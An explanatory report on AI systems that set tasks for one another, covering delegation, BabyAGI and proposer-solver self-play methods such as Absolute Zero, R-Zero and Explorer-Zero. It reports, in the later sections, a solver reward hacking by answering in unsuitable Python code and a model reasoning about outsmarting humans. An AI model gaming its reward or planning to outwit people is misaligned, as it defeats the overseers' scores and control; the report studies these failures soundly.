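# AI systems that set tasks for one another without human direction

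## What it means for AI systems to set tasks for one another

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly work on tasks that people give them, such as answering a user's question or handling invoices according to a company's written instructions. Some systems also write tasks for other systems. One model writes mathematics problems for another to train on. An agent that maintains a piece of software might request a second agent's help with a fault that no person had noticed. People are still involved in all such arrangements, since they built the systems, pay for the computing and usually set some broad goal at the start, but how much direction they give varies.

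### Models, agents and training by reward

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it on huge collections of writing. Whenever the model predicts the next piece of text badly, the training procedure slightly adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The finished model can answer questions and write code, but by itself it stops after each output until it receives more input.

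An agent is a model that takes actions in steps, with tools, towards a goal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow by its cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Ordinary software called a harness keeps the cycle going by running the tools and returning the results to the model. An agent repairing a broken program, for example, reads the code, changes a line, runs the program, reads the error message and changes another line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists delegating tasks to other agents as an ordinary agent action, along with creating files and acting on the web.

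In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a machine can do the scoring by comparing an answer with a known one or by running the code. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the aim of this training. For a task with a single score at the end, the aim is to choose the weights that maximize the average of R(q, τ), where q is a task from a pool Π, τ is the record of the model's attempt at q in an environment E, and R is the score. A person or a machine can supply each of Π, E and R independently.

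### The three parts of a task

In this report, a task has an instruction, a setting in which to carry it out, and a verifier to tell whether it was done. The verifier may be a program, a rule or another model.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its possible states, the actions it allows, how each action changes the state, the part of the state the agent can see, and the reward. Engineers often build simulated environments because real ones are expensive, risky and impossible to reset after a mistake.

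*PhoneWorld* (2026) describes a system that builds practice tasks in imitation phone apps. Each task consists of a goal in plain language, a starting state for the app, a limit on the number of steps, and a verifier, which is a program that inspects the agent's final answer or the app's data. The system produces the goal and the verifier together. The parts of a task depend closely on one another. If the goal is to move Thursday's dentist appointment to Friday, the calendar has to contain a dentist appointment on Thursday, the app has to allow changes of date, and the verifier has to be able to find the new entry. If any of these is missing, the task is unusable, even though the instruction still reads well.

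An AI system that writes only the instruction leaves most of the work of setting a task to somebody else. An AI system can also write the check. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests this skill by giving an agent an instruction and an environment and asking it to write a program that returns PASS or FAIL on proposed solutions. The agent cannot see the cases the researchers will use to judge its program, so it can only test its draft on good and bad solutions that it makes up. Its tests will therefore miss any error it fails to imagine.

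### Delegation, timers and conversation

Task generation means creating a task that no human wrote or asked for, while delegation means passing on part of a task that someone else has already set. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation, from the user's side, as transferring to the system the authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use a stricter definition, in which delegation also involves responsibility and accountability for the result, clear roles, and some ground for trust between the parties, so dividing a job into parts is not enough.

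The two are hard to tell apart when the original request is vague. Tomašev and colleagues allow for coarse requests that the receiving agent must break down further and, at the extreme, for agents that pursue any number of sub-goals without asking permission. A workable test is whether someone who had only the original request could have written the list of tasks. "Plan my trip to Helsinki" more or less implies a flight and a hotel, but not rewriting the airline's booking software because the agent found a bug in it. Sensible people will differ on many cases in between, such as a visa application that turns out to be necessary halfway through.

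Scheduled automation is easier to distinguish from AI systems setting tasks for one another, because a person still writes the task and only the starting time is automatic. A timer can start a backup every night, or run a language model each morning to summarise the news, without anyone acting at that moment.

Agents can also exchange many messages without setting each other tasks. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format through which agents from different makers communicate, has separate data structures for messages and tasks. According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, an agent that receives a message can reply with another message, which completes the interaction, or with a task, which it then processes until the task is completed, cancelled, rejected or failed. Agents can exchange messages to settle the scope of a job before any task exists. A finished task can never restart,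 so every follow-up becomes a new task. In the documentation's example, a client books a flight to Helsinki, then a hotel and a snowmobile trip based on the flight, then a spa visit based on the hotel. This makes it possible to count how many tasks each finished task leads to, but the count may include simple replies, because the protocol also lets an agent record a simple reply as a task that is already complete.

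### Five things that somebody has to supply

"Without human direction" covers too much ground to be useful as a yes-or-no label. It helps to ask who supplies each of the following:

- the overall goal
- the individual task
- the check on the result
- the resources, meaning computing time, money, data and access to other systems
- the decision to stop

The answers can differ from one another, and some are mixed. If an agent proposes a task and waits for a person to approve it, both have helped supply it. How independently the agent works doesn't determine the answers either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats autonomy as a matter of how often an agent pauses for approval while it acts. An agent could work for a week without pausing on a task that a person specified in full detail, while another could come up with its own tasks but stop for approval before each one.

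About the overall goal there is an older literature. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate their own goals and their own learning signals. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) separates these from agents that get their goals from outside, and calls an agent "teachable" if other agents can influence how it forms its goals. Some teachable agents generate no goals at all and depend wholly on others. This has an awkward consequence for groups of agents. An agent may show no initiative whatever, do exactly what it is told, and still be working without human direction, because the one telling it is another agent. (Experiments in which agents pick their own goals are a subject in themselves.)

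Checking results deserves as much attention as setting goals, because a badly chosen task does limited damage if a person reads every result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including in safety evaluations, and warns that the human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

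### The ladder from L0 to L4

Yang and colleagues have a more formal way to describe how people withdraw from the training of a model. Their ladder has five levels:

- L0, per-instance human supervision. People supply an answer, a preference or a judgment for every training example.
- L1, human-grounded evaluation. People put their standards into a reusable judge, such as a scoring model or a marking scheme, and the judge scores many attempts.
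- L2, reward beyond human evaluation. The score comes mainly from other evidence: the model's confidence, agreement among its answers, a stored reference, or what happens when a program runs. The tasks and environments still come largely from outside the training process.
- L3, experience beyond human design. The training process generates, finds or rearranges its own tasks and environments. People set broad goals, limits and starting conditions.
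- L4, autonomous co-evolution. Tasks, scores and the model all adapt to one another in a lasting loop, and people confine themselves to intent, safety constraints and independent oversight.

The levels apply to parts of a training process, so one system can be at two levels. In the usual method of training chatbots on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers (L0), and a reward model learned from those comparisons then scores new answers (L1). L4 is an ideal. POET, a 2019 system in which environments and agents evolved together, is discussed under that level, but people had fixed its reward from outside.

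Machines set tasks only at L3 and above. Even at those levels, Yang and colleagues stress, human intent still enters through objectives, initial data, tools, environments, safety constraints and audits. The recurring human work of writing or marking each new example shrinks. A higher level therefore does not indicate that a system is more capable or better behaved, and each step up brings its own kind of error. Scores based on agreement can reinforce a mistake that all the model's answers share, and machine-set tasks may be invalid or far too easy.

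The ladder describes training well, which is all it was meant to do. It doesn't cover who pays or who can switch the process off, and it has no place for an agent that is already working for a customer and not learning. These gaps are the reason to keep the five questions alongside it.

### Four cases

Four examples show how much the answers can differ. In the first column below, a coordinating agent splits a user's travel request among other agents. BabyAGI, a program from March 2023, kept its own to-do list. The proposer is a model that writes training problems. The maintenance agent is an invented example, described in full at the end of this section.

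| | Travel coordinator | BabyAGI | Training proposer | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | User | User | Researchers | Owner, in general terms |
| Individual task | Coordinator, within the request | User wrote the first, program wrote the rest | Proposer | Agent |
| Check | User judges the trip | None built in | Interpreter that people built | Agent |
| Resources | User and service provider | User's paid account | Researchers | Two separate owners |
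| Decision to stop | Work ends with the request | User switches it off | Researchers | Each owner, for one agent only |

The travel coordinator is a simple case of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues would call the relationship hierarchical because an orchestrator, the agent in charge, hands pieces of the job to sub-agents. It may write twenty instructions that the user never sees, but they all serve the user's request, and the work ends once the trip is booked.

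BabyAGI is harder to classify. Yohei Nakajima, who wrote it, was a partner at a Seattle venture capital firm and, by his own account, not a professional programmer. Kahn reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023) that Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for start-ups and wondered whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, could run a whole company. The published version of BabyAGI had 105 lines of code. A user typed in an objective and a first task, and the program then ran an endless loop. It sent the model the top task on the list, along with the objective and some context from earlier work, and stored the result. It then asked the model for new tasks based on that result, had the model reorder the list, and began again.

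No person could have written the tenth task on that list in advance, because it depended on the results of the previous nine. That is a reason to call the process task generation. But every task served an objective that a person had typed a few minutes earlier, so one could equally describe the program as breaking up a request. The systems setting tasks for one another were also hardly separate, since the "execution agent", "task creation agent" and "prioritization agent" in the code were three functions that sent different prompts to OpenAI.

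The tasks also had little effect. Kahn noted that the original version did not carry out its responses, although other developers soon built versions that acted on the internet. The loop did not check whether a result was any good before creating new tasks from it. It also had no stopping condition, and OpenAI charged for every call. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Kahn interviewed, thought accidental bills were the most immediate danger of such programs, and many users must have decided when to stop because of the bill. Nakajima has since archived the original, according to the Ecosyste.ms software catalogue entry *BabyAGI*, and its successor carries a warning against production use.

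When a model proposes training problems, it is clearly the author of each one. In Absolute Zero, one of the systems that Yang and colleagues discuss, a single model proposes programming problems and then tries to solve them. Nobody asks for a particular problem or needs its answer, because the problems exist to make the solver better. But people set tight limits on the process. They chose the starting model, wrote the rules that reward proposing and solving, and supplied the Python interpreter that runs the code and so determines what is correct. Yang and colleagues also describe "self-challenging" agents that write more of the task themselves, including an instruction, a program to verify the result, an example solution and some examples of failure, though the tools these agents practise with still come from outside.

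The maintenance agent has the least human direction of the four, and it needs only ordinary technology. For example, a company's agent might look after a small open-source library that reads dates out of documents. An engineer gave it a standing instruction in the spring to keep the library reliable, and a timer starts it at two every morning. One night it reads through the code and finds a bug that no user has reported: the library crashes when a document gives the date 29 February without a year. The agent asks another company's testing agent for tests of dates without a year. It attaches the current code and a repaired copy, and specifies that the tests must fail on the current code and pass on the repaired copy.

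That request has all three parts of a task, and no person supplied any of them. It counts as task generation because nobody, including the engineer, could have learned from the instruction "keep the library reliable" that 29 February was a problem. The timer does not affect this. If the engineer had written "every night, ask the testing agent for tests of any function that has none", the same message would have been scheduled delegation, even if everyone was asleep when it was sent. If the engineer had read the finding and pressed a button to send the request, a person would have shared in setting the task. If the two agents had only exchanged remarks about leap years, there would have been no task.

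The second company is in a stranger position than the first, because its agent did as it was asked, on the company's own computers, for a reason the company has never heard of. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents in future markets will act for different people, organisations or other agents, with objectives unknown to those they deal with. Delegation in their full sense would transfer responsibility along with the work, and here it is hard to say who accepted any. The first company can switch off its own agent, but unless somebody also sends a cancellation, the testing agent will continue the work it has accepted. If its tests find two more faults, the maintenance agent will have two more requests to write the next time the timer goes off.

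## How one model sets problems that another can learn from

A training proposer writes problems only as practice for another model, unlike the maintenance agent, which requested tests because somebody's software needed them. Developers want machines to write these problems because reinforcement learning uses up many problems with checkable answers, and people write them slowly.

### One round of the loop

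The proposer writes problems and the solver attempts them. (Some papers call the proposer a "challenger" or a "generator".) Developers can train two separate copies of a model for the two roles, or give a single model two different prompts. A typical round goes like this:

1. The proposer writes a batch of problems, often with a few earlier problems in its prompt as examples.
2. A filter throws out problems that are malformed or impossible to check.
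3. The solver attempts each remaining problem several times. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
4. The verifier marks every attempt. The share of attempts that succeed is the solve rate.
5. The training algorithm rewards the solver for its successes. It gives the proposer a learnability reward, a score that pays for problems the solver sometimes but not always solves.
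6. The next round starts with the updated models.

The proposer and solver need not alternate after every update. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a schedule that updates the proposer five times and then the solver ten times, because a single update barely changes what the solver can do. The solver's accuracy drops sharply each time it receives a new set of questions.

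The repeated attempts help estimate how hard the problem is and give the solver something to learn from. Many of these systems train with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If all the attempts get the same score, every difference is zero and the solver learns nothing from that problem.

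*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a group of attempts is wasted because they all succeed or all fail. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, this probability is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For eight attempts, it is less than 1% when the solver gets the problem right half of the time, and about 66% when the solver gets it right one time in twenty. Problems that are much too hard or much too easy therefore use a lot of computing for very little training.

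These methods are forms of self-play, in which a model improves by playing against, or setting problems for, itself or copies of itself. They descend directly from asymmetric self-play, which Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017. In asymmetric self-play, one agent acts in an environment, and a second agent then tries to reach the same end state. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reward pushes the first agent towards actions that are hard to imitate. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea further back, to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003 in which one agent invents questions for another to answer.

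### Absolute Zero and the Python interpreter

Zhao and colleagues trained one model in both roles on problems about short programs in the programming language Python. Every problem comes from a program, an input and the output that the program produces. For example, the program might add up the even numbers in a list, the input might be the list 3, 4, 10, and the output would be 14. Hiding different parts of this gives three kinds of problem:

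- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input, and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that produces that output. The list 14 would do as well as the original list, so the verifier runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs.
- In induction, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. The verifier also tries the program on pairs that the solver has not seen, so memorising the visible ones doesn't help.

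The proposer never has to supply an answer. For deduction and abduction, it writes a program and an input, and the Python interpreter computes the output. For induction, it takes a program from an earlier round and writes new inputs and a description, and the interpreter computes the outputs. Because the outputs come from running the program, the problem has a correct answer even if the proposer would have predicted the program's output incorrectly.

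Before a problem reaches the solver, the interpreter runs it through three checks. The program must finish without an error and return something. It must not use certain packages that could damage the machine it runs on. It must also give the same output each time, since otherwise no single answer would be right. Zhao and colleagues test the last condition by running the program just twice, to save computing, so a program whose output rarely varies could pass. Valid problems go into a store, which began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. The proposer later sees a few of the stored problems with an instruction to write something different.

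The proposer's reward is 0 if the solver's attempts at a problem all fail or all succeed. Otherwise, it is 1 − r, where r is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer. Both roles also lose points for badly formatted output.

Zhao and colleagues trained models from the open Qwen2.5 family and tested them on nine sets of human-written coding and mathematics problems. A version with 7 billion weights, already specialised in code, raised its average score from 40.2% to 50.4%. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model at the time, which other researchers had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. The model gained 15.2 points in mathematics and 5 in coding, although it had practised only on Python puzzles. Bigger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a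 weaker model from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, less than an existing method achieved with human-written problems.

Training the proposer improved results only slightly in an experiment by Zhao and colleagues. When they stopped training that role and merely prompted the current solver to write problems, the average score fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. Removing the earlier problems from the proposer's prompt lowered the score more, by 3 points. The researchers suspect that training one model in two roles at once makes the roles interfere with each other, which would hide some of the benefit of a better proposer.

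### What to pay the proposer

An interpreter can check only problems written as programs. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to work without an interpreter. Its proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, without answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of attempts that give that answer, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Without the penalty, the reward is highest when exactly half of the attempts give that answer.

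The two formulas behave quite differently. For eight attempts, and leaving out penalties, they pay:

| Share of attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2/8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4/8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8/8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to problems that the solver barely manages, although they describe problems of moderate difficulty as the best rewarded. A problem solved once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while one that is never solved gets zero. Chance weakens this effect slightly, because a problem that the solver rarely gets right will often produce eight failures. The expected reward is 1 − s − (1 − s)⁸, where s is the solver's true chance of success. This is highest when s is about 26%, so the best problem for the proposer in Absolute Zero is distinctly harder than the best one in R-Zero.

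A bigger difference is what the fractions measure. In Absolute Zero, 4/8 means that four of eight attempts matched the answer the interpreter computed, whereas in R-Zero it means that four of the eight matched one another.

Suppose the proposer asks how many zeros there are at the end of 100!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The correct answer is 24, but it is easy to get 20 by counting the twenty multiples of 5 and forgetting that 25, 50, 75 and 100 each contain a second factor of 5. Suppose also that, of eight attempts, four give 20, three give 24 and one gives 11. R-Zero treats 20, the most common answer, as correct. The proposer receives the full reward of 1 because exactly half the attempts agree, and the solver's training then rewards answers of 20 and gives nothing for 24. In Absolute Zero, the same question could be a program that multiplies out the number and counts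 the zeros, and the interpreter would return 24. The solve rate would be 3/8, the proposer would receive 0.625, and the three correct attempts would be rewarded.

The majority answer can be wrong because all the attempts come from a single model. If eight people guessed independently, their errors would tend to differ, but eight attempts from one model reflect the same gaps in knowledge and often contain the same mistake. When all eight contain it, R-Zero never corrects it, because it can't distinguish a unanimous mistake from a correct answer to an easy question.

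Huang and colleagues guard against some of this by filtering the questions. After training the proposer for a while, they freeze it, have it write 8,000 questions, and keep only those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. Very low agreement is often a sign that the question is ambiguous or makes no sense. When they removed this filter, the average score on tests of general reasoning fell from 31.2% to 26.7%.

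R-Zero worked, at least for a while, despite the weakness of majority voting. It raised a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights from an average of 42.6% on seven mathematics tests to about 49%. When Huang and colleagues trained the same model with Absolute Zero, it reached 46.4%. R-Zero may have done better despite its unreliable answers because its mathematics questions, written in words, are closer to those tests than Absolute Zero's Python puzzles are.

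### Language Self-Play

Many requests have no single correct answer, so neither an interpreter nor a vote can mark the attempts. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, trained a model on everyday instructions of this kind and took the scores from a reward model, as in the usual training of chatbots. They also simplified the contest between the roles. If R(q, a) is the score of answer a to request q, the solver tries to make the average of R as high as possible, and the proposer tries to make it as low as possible:

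min over proposers, max over solvers, of the average of R(q, a)

The proposer and solver play a minimax game, in which the solver writes several answers to each request and the proposer's reward is the negative of the answers' average score. The proposer therefore earns the most from requests that the solver fails every time, which earn nothing in Absolute Zero. The requests did get harder. One request after 500 rounds was to explain how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. One after 1,500 rounds was to create a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters.

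The proposer can lower the solver's score most quickly by writing gibberish. A penalty for straying too far from the original model's language helped to prevent this, but some runs still degenerated. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when code was unsuitable, because the reward model gave such answers high scores. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that the designers of the score did not intend. In response, Kuba and colleagues had the original model rate every exchange on a seven-point scale, with points for a clear request and a useful answer, and added the rating to both roles' rewards. This rewarded both the proposer and the solver for sensible exchanges, so the game was no longer purely adversarial. By their account, training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

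The gains were modest. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original, which had 3 billion weights. Two identical models would each win a third and tie the rest. Ordinary training on human-written instructions gave nearly the same result, 40.9%. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) warns of a similar imbalance in self-play for software agents, where the proposer can earn its full reward in several ways that disadvantage the solver. It suggests limiting self-play so that the proposer never fully exploits the rules.

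### Tasks that need tools

Unlike a puzzle, which contains everything the solver needs, a task for an agent also depends on the environment the agent works in. For example, an agent can move a dentist appointment only if the appointment is already in the calendar. A model that sets tasks for a shop's software after reading only the manual cannot know which orders exist.

Zhou and colleagues therefore let the proposer use the tools before it writes a task. Their "self-challenging" agents, described in the previous section, write a checking program and worked examples with each instruction. A filter runs the program on the examples and keeps the task only if the program accepts the example solution and rejects all three examples of failure.

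Only 5.2% of the tasks passed this filter. A weaker filter, which required only that the checking program run, kept 47.7%. Also requiring the example solution to pass cut this to 9.5%, but lax checking programs then survived more often than strict ones, because a program that accepts almost anything will also accept the example solution. The failure examples solved this problem. One of the researchers read 50 attempts for each version of the filter and found no wrongly accepted attempts under the full version. Many tasks were still impossible, usually because the instruction left something out. For example, one request was to return "one of my latest orders" without specifying which.

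Training on 800 of these tasks raised Llama-3.1-8B's average success rate from 12.0% to 23.5% across four environments, which covered calculation, web browsing, a shop and an airline. In an earlier method, the same model wrote instructions without exploring and then judged its own attempts. That method reached 12.9%, and its success rate on the airline tasks fell to zero. Zhou and colleagues used a fixed model as the proposer and gave it no reward, so the tasks did not get harder as the solver improved.

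In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a proposer writes questions for a solver that answers them by searching for documents. The proposer starts with an answer from a prepared list, such as a person's name, runs a series of searches about it, and writes a question that leads to it. The proposer could easily cheat by writing a question that has a different answer, or none, so the solver first has to answer the question without searching, using the documents the proposer found mixed with some irrelevant ones. If the solver fails, the question is discarded. If it succeeds, it then attempts the question several times with a search tool and without those documents.

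The proposer's reward is again 1 minus the solve rate, but the proposer still receives the full reward of 1 when every attempt at a question fails. That makes more sense here than it would in Absolute Zero, because the document check has already shown that the answer can be found. However, the check cannot detect a second correct answer that none of the documents mention, and a language model decides whether each answer matches the expected one. Lu and colleagues report improvements on all their benchmarks for models with and without earlier search training.

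*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) targets a more general skill, choosing the right tool and filling in its details. Its proposer writes a user's request, a menu of tools and the tool call, or exact command, that the solver should produce. A program checks that the tool is on the menu, that the call includes every required detail, and that the values in it appear in the request. A call can pass all three checks and still be the wrong response, so the solver also rates how well the call fits the request, and a later filter keeps only problems on which the solver's own answers match the proposer's. The proposer and solver started as the same model, so they could still agree on a mistake.

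Tool-R0 gives the proposer a difficulty reward of 1 for any problem solved in two to six of eight attempts. The reward tapers off smoothly outside that range, so a problem solved all eight times still earns about 0.11, but a problem that is never solved earns 0. The reward has this shape because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty, and the proposer should not lose out because of chance. Replacing the smooth slopes with sudden drops to zero lowered the final score by 3.7 points.

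This method raised a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model's average score on five benchmarks from 24.9% to 47.8%. The best of four human-curated data sets raised the same model's average to 46.1%. Other findings are hard to reconcile with those of Absolute Zero. The 3-billion-weight model gained only 4.5 points, whereas in Absolute Zero larger models gained more. Freezing the proposer lowered performance by 6.2 points, compared with 1.4 in Zhao and colleagues' nearest equivalent. Using one set of weights for both roles, as Absolute Zero does, lowered it by 17.4 points. The two studies used different tasks, models and rewards, so it isn't yet clear which results are general.

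Difficulty itself may not be the right thing to reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to questions about images, points out that a question can confuse the solver without requiring any tool. Practising on such a question may do little to improve the solver's use of tools.

### Explorer-Zero and longer tasks

Wasted attempts are a much bigger problem on long tasks. If a task takes ten steps and the solver always makes a mistake somewhere, every attempt scores zero, even though some get much further than others. Explorer-Zero, from October 2026, deals with this by having the proposer leave checkpoints.

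The proposer begins by exploring the environment, such as a set of simulated apps for payments, to-do lists and shared expenses. It then announces a task and carries it out itself. Whenever it finishes a meaningful part, it can declare a subtask. The system saves a snapshot of the environment at each declared subtask and another when the task is complete. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the written task. The verifier compares the solver's changes with those in the snapshots. The proposer has already reached all these states, so the task must be possible, which was also an attraction of asymmetric self-play.

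A solver that completes the whole task earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns the fraction of subtasks it completed, in any order. The proposer's difficulty reward uses the same formula as R-Zero's, 1 − |2p − 1|, but here p is the share of attempts that reached the right final state, not a measure of agreement among the attempts. The proposer earns extra for each subtask and for using a variety of actions.

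Liu and colleagues tested the method in three environments: ALFWorld, a household described in text; ScienceWorld, a text-based science laboratory; and AppWorld, the set of apps. The success rates below, in percent, are for models with 4 billion weights in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and 30 billion in AppWorld.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.14 | 7.03 | 25.15 |
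| R-Zero | 24.28 | 24.76 | 47.32 |
| Self-Challenging Agents | 66.40 | 35.69 | 51.93 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.07 | 42.92 | 59.67 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.71 | 49.63 | 62.65 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.57 | 63.26 | 69.20 |

On AppWorld, self-play came within three points of training on human-written tasks. Scores vary by about that much between repeated evaluations, so the two methods performed close to equally. This is notable because AppWorld's creators reported that generating its data took five months of human work. The gaps in the other two environments are wider, at about eleven and seven points. The R-Zero and Self-Challenging figures come from Liu and colleagues' own adaptations of those methods, and R-Zero was not designed for tasks like these. Human-written tasks still help after self-play, as the last row shows.

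Most of the improvement came from how the system builds and checks its tasks. When the proposer wrote tasks without exploring, and the solver's most common end state was taken as correct, the system scored 29.5% on AppWorld. Letting the proposer explore and carry out its own task raised the score to 45.8%, and adding subtasks raised it to 59.7%. By the end of training, 22% of the solver's attempts earned no reward with subtasks, compared with 39% without them.

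### When the verifier is wrong

The solver's and proposer's rewards both depend on the verifier's marks. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the solver becomes more likely to give that answer, and the proposer's reward is based on a false estimate of the problem's difficulty. That estimate then shapes the next batch of problems, so a marking error can affect later problems in a way it would not if humans had written them.

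R-Zero provides the clearest measurements. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions at each of three points in training and compared the majority answers with those of GPT-4o, a stronger model whose answers they treated as correct. The share that matched fell from 79% at step 15 to 69% at step 30 and 63% at step 45. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o makes mistakes too. The questions were getting harder, as intended, since the solver from step 15 answered 59% of the first set correctly and 47% of the third. But the solver's majority answer is more often wrong on questions it finds hard, so the proposer was steadily moving towards questions that the system could not mark reliably.

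The loop's own statistics would hardly reveal wrong answers in the training set, because the proposer always aims for one-half agreement and the filter always keeps questions with three to seven matching answers out of ten. In tests with human-written problems, however, the 4-billion-weight model's average in mathematics reached 49.1% at step 45 and then fell to 46.5% at step 60. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, was already declining after step 15. Huang and colleagues describe the falling accuracy of the training answers as a potential bottleneck, though they did not show that it caused the decline.

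Yang and colleagues warn in their survey that the solver, the proposer and the evaluator can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stalls or gets worse. This is easiest to imagine when the evaluator is a judge model that is also being trained. If the judge slightly favours long answers, the solver starts writing longer ones, the proposer shifts to requests where length makes the difference, and the judge then learns from examples where length always seems to matter. They could all keep earning good scores. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge together with the proposer and solver so that self-play can cover open-ended tasks, and such a system needs some outside measure to rule this problem out.

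Designers can try to make the verifier more independent of the solver. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) changes R-Zero by using several variants of the solver and giving the proposer extra reward for questions on which the variants' majority answers differ. That could expose a mistake that only one variant makes, but variants of a single model may well share their mistakes. Where the task allows it, running code or comparing database records is more reliable, because the result does not depend on any model's judgment.

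The Python interpreter in Absolute Zero checks whether an answer is correct, but not whether the puzzle was worth solving or how the solver reasoned about it. During training with Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues found the model reasoning about a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called it an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight. It may have been just odd text from a small model, but nothing in the reward would have discouraged it. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that Explorer-Zero's snapshots can show that a task is complete, but not that it was safe or appropriate.

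People and their tests are also still needed to decide when to stop training. Huang and colleagues report R-Zero's scores after 45 steps, when the 4-billion-weight model did best. Nothing inside the loop distinguishes that step from the next fifteen, and they could see the peak only because they had kept a set of human-written problems out of the training.

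## What makes a generated task new and worth doing

A system that keeps setting tasks needs some way to judge whether each task is new and worth doing, as well as how hard it is. A problem that a solver gets right in about half of its attempts is probably hard enough to learn from, but the proposer may have written nearly the same problem many times before, and the answer may interest no one.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

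A task can be different from earlier tasks, difficult, learnable (meaning that the solver gets better at it with practice) or useful to somebody. Good tasks often have several of these properties, but each can occur without the other three:

- Different: adding two seven-digit numbers that nobody has added before. A program can write such sums forever, but a solver that can already add learns nothing from them, and nobody wants the totals.
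- Difficult: predicting the next hundred tosses of a fair coin, when the proposer has set the same task every day for a month.
- Learnable: a game with two buttons, one of which always wins, that the proposer has already set for many earlier solvers. A new solver wins half of the time at first and every time after a few tries.
- Useful: backing up a company's files tonight, exactly as last night.

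Rewarding tasks based on their solve rates would favor the button game, at least for a few rounds. A training system can detect the first three properties from its record of past tasks and the solver's attempts. Usefulness is harder to detect because it depends on what people outside the system want. Yang and colleagues write that generated tasks help a model only while they remain diverse, solvable and relevant, and relevance is hard to detect for the same reason.

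### PowerPlay and POET

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes a system that searches for a new task and a change to the solver at the same time. In each round, it accepts the first combination it finds in which the old solver fails the new task, the changed solver succeeds, and the changed solver can still do every earlier task.

The search tries combinations in order of increasing computation, so the "simplest" unsolved task is the one that takes the least computation to invent, solve and check. At first, copying an input to the output might qualify, but not once the solver can copy any input. Doing an old task faster or with less storage also counts as a new task.

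This rule guarantees that every task is new to the solver and that the solver can learn it, but it doesn't test whether the task is useful. Schmidhuber accepted that self-made tasks might not help the solver with tasks set from outside, and might even slow it down. He suggested regularly inserting outside goals. The search is also greedy, so a long run of easy tasks could keep the solver from hard ones. The paper ends with a warning against running a general version on networked computers without control, because its behaviour would be hard to predict and might conflict with what people want.

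POET drops PowerPlay's guarantee and works on many tasks at once. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a small neural network. The system starts with flat ground and repeats three steps:

1. It randomly changes courses on which the walker already does well, and tries a walker on each new version. It keeps versions that score between 50 and 300 points, where 230 counts as solved, and favours those least like earlier courses.
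2. It trains every walker on its own course.
3. It tries each walker on the other courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

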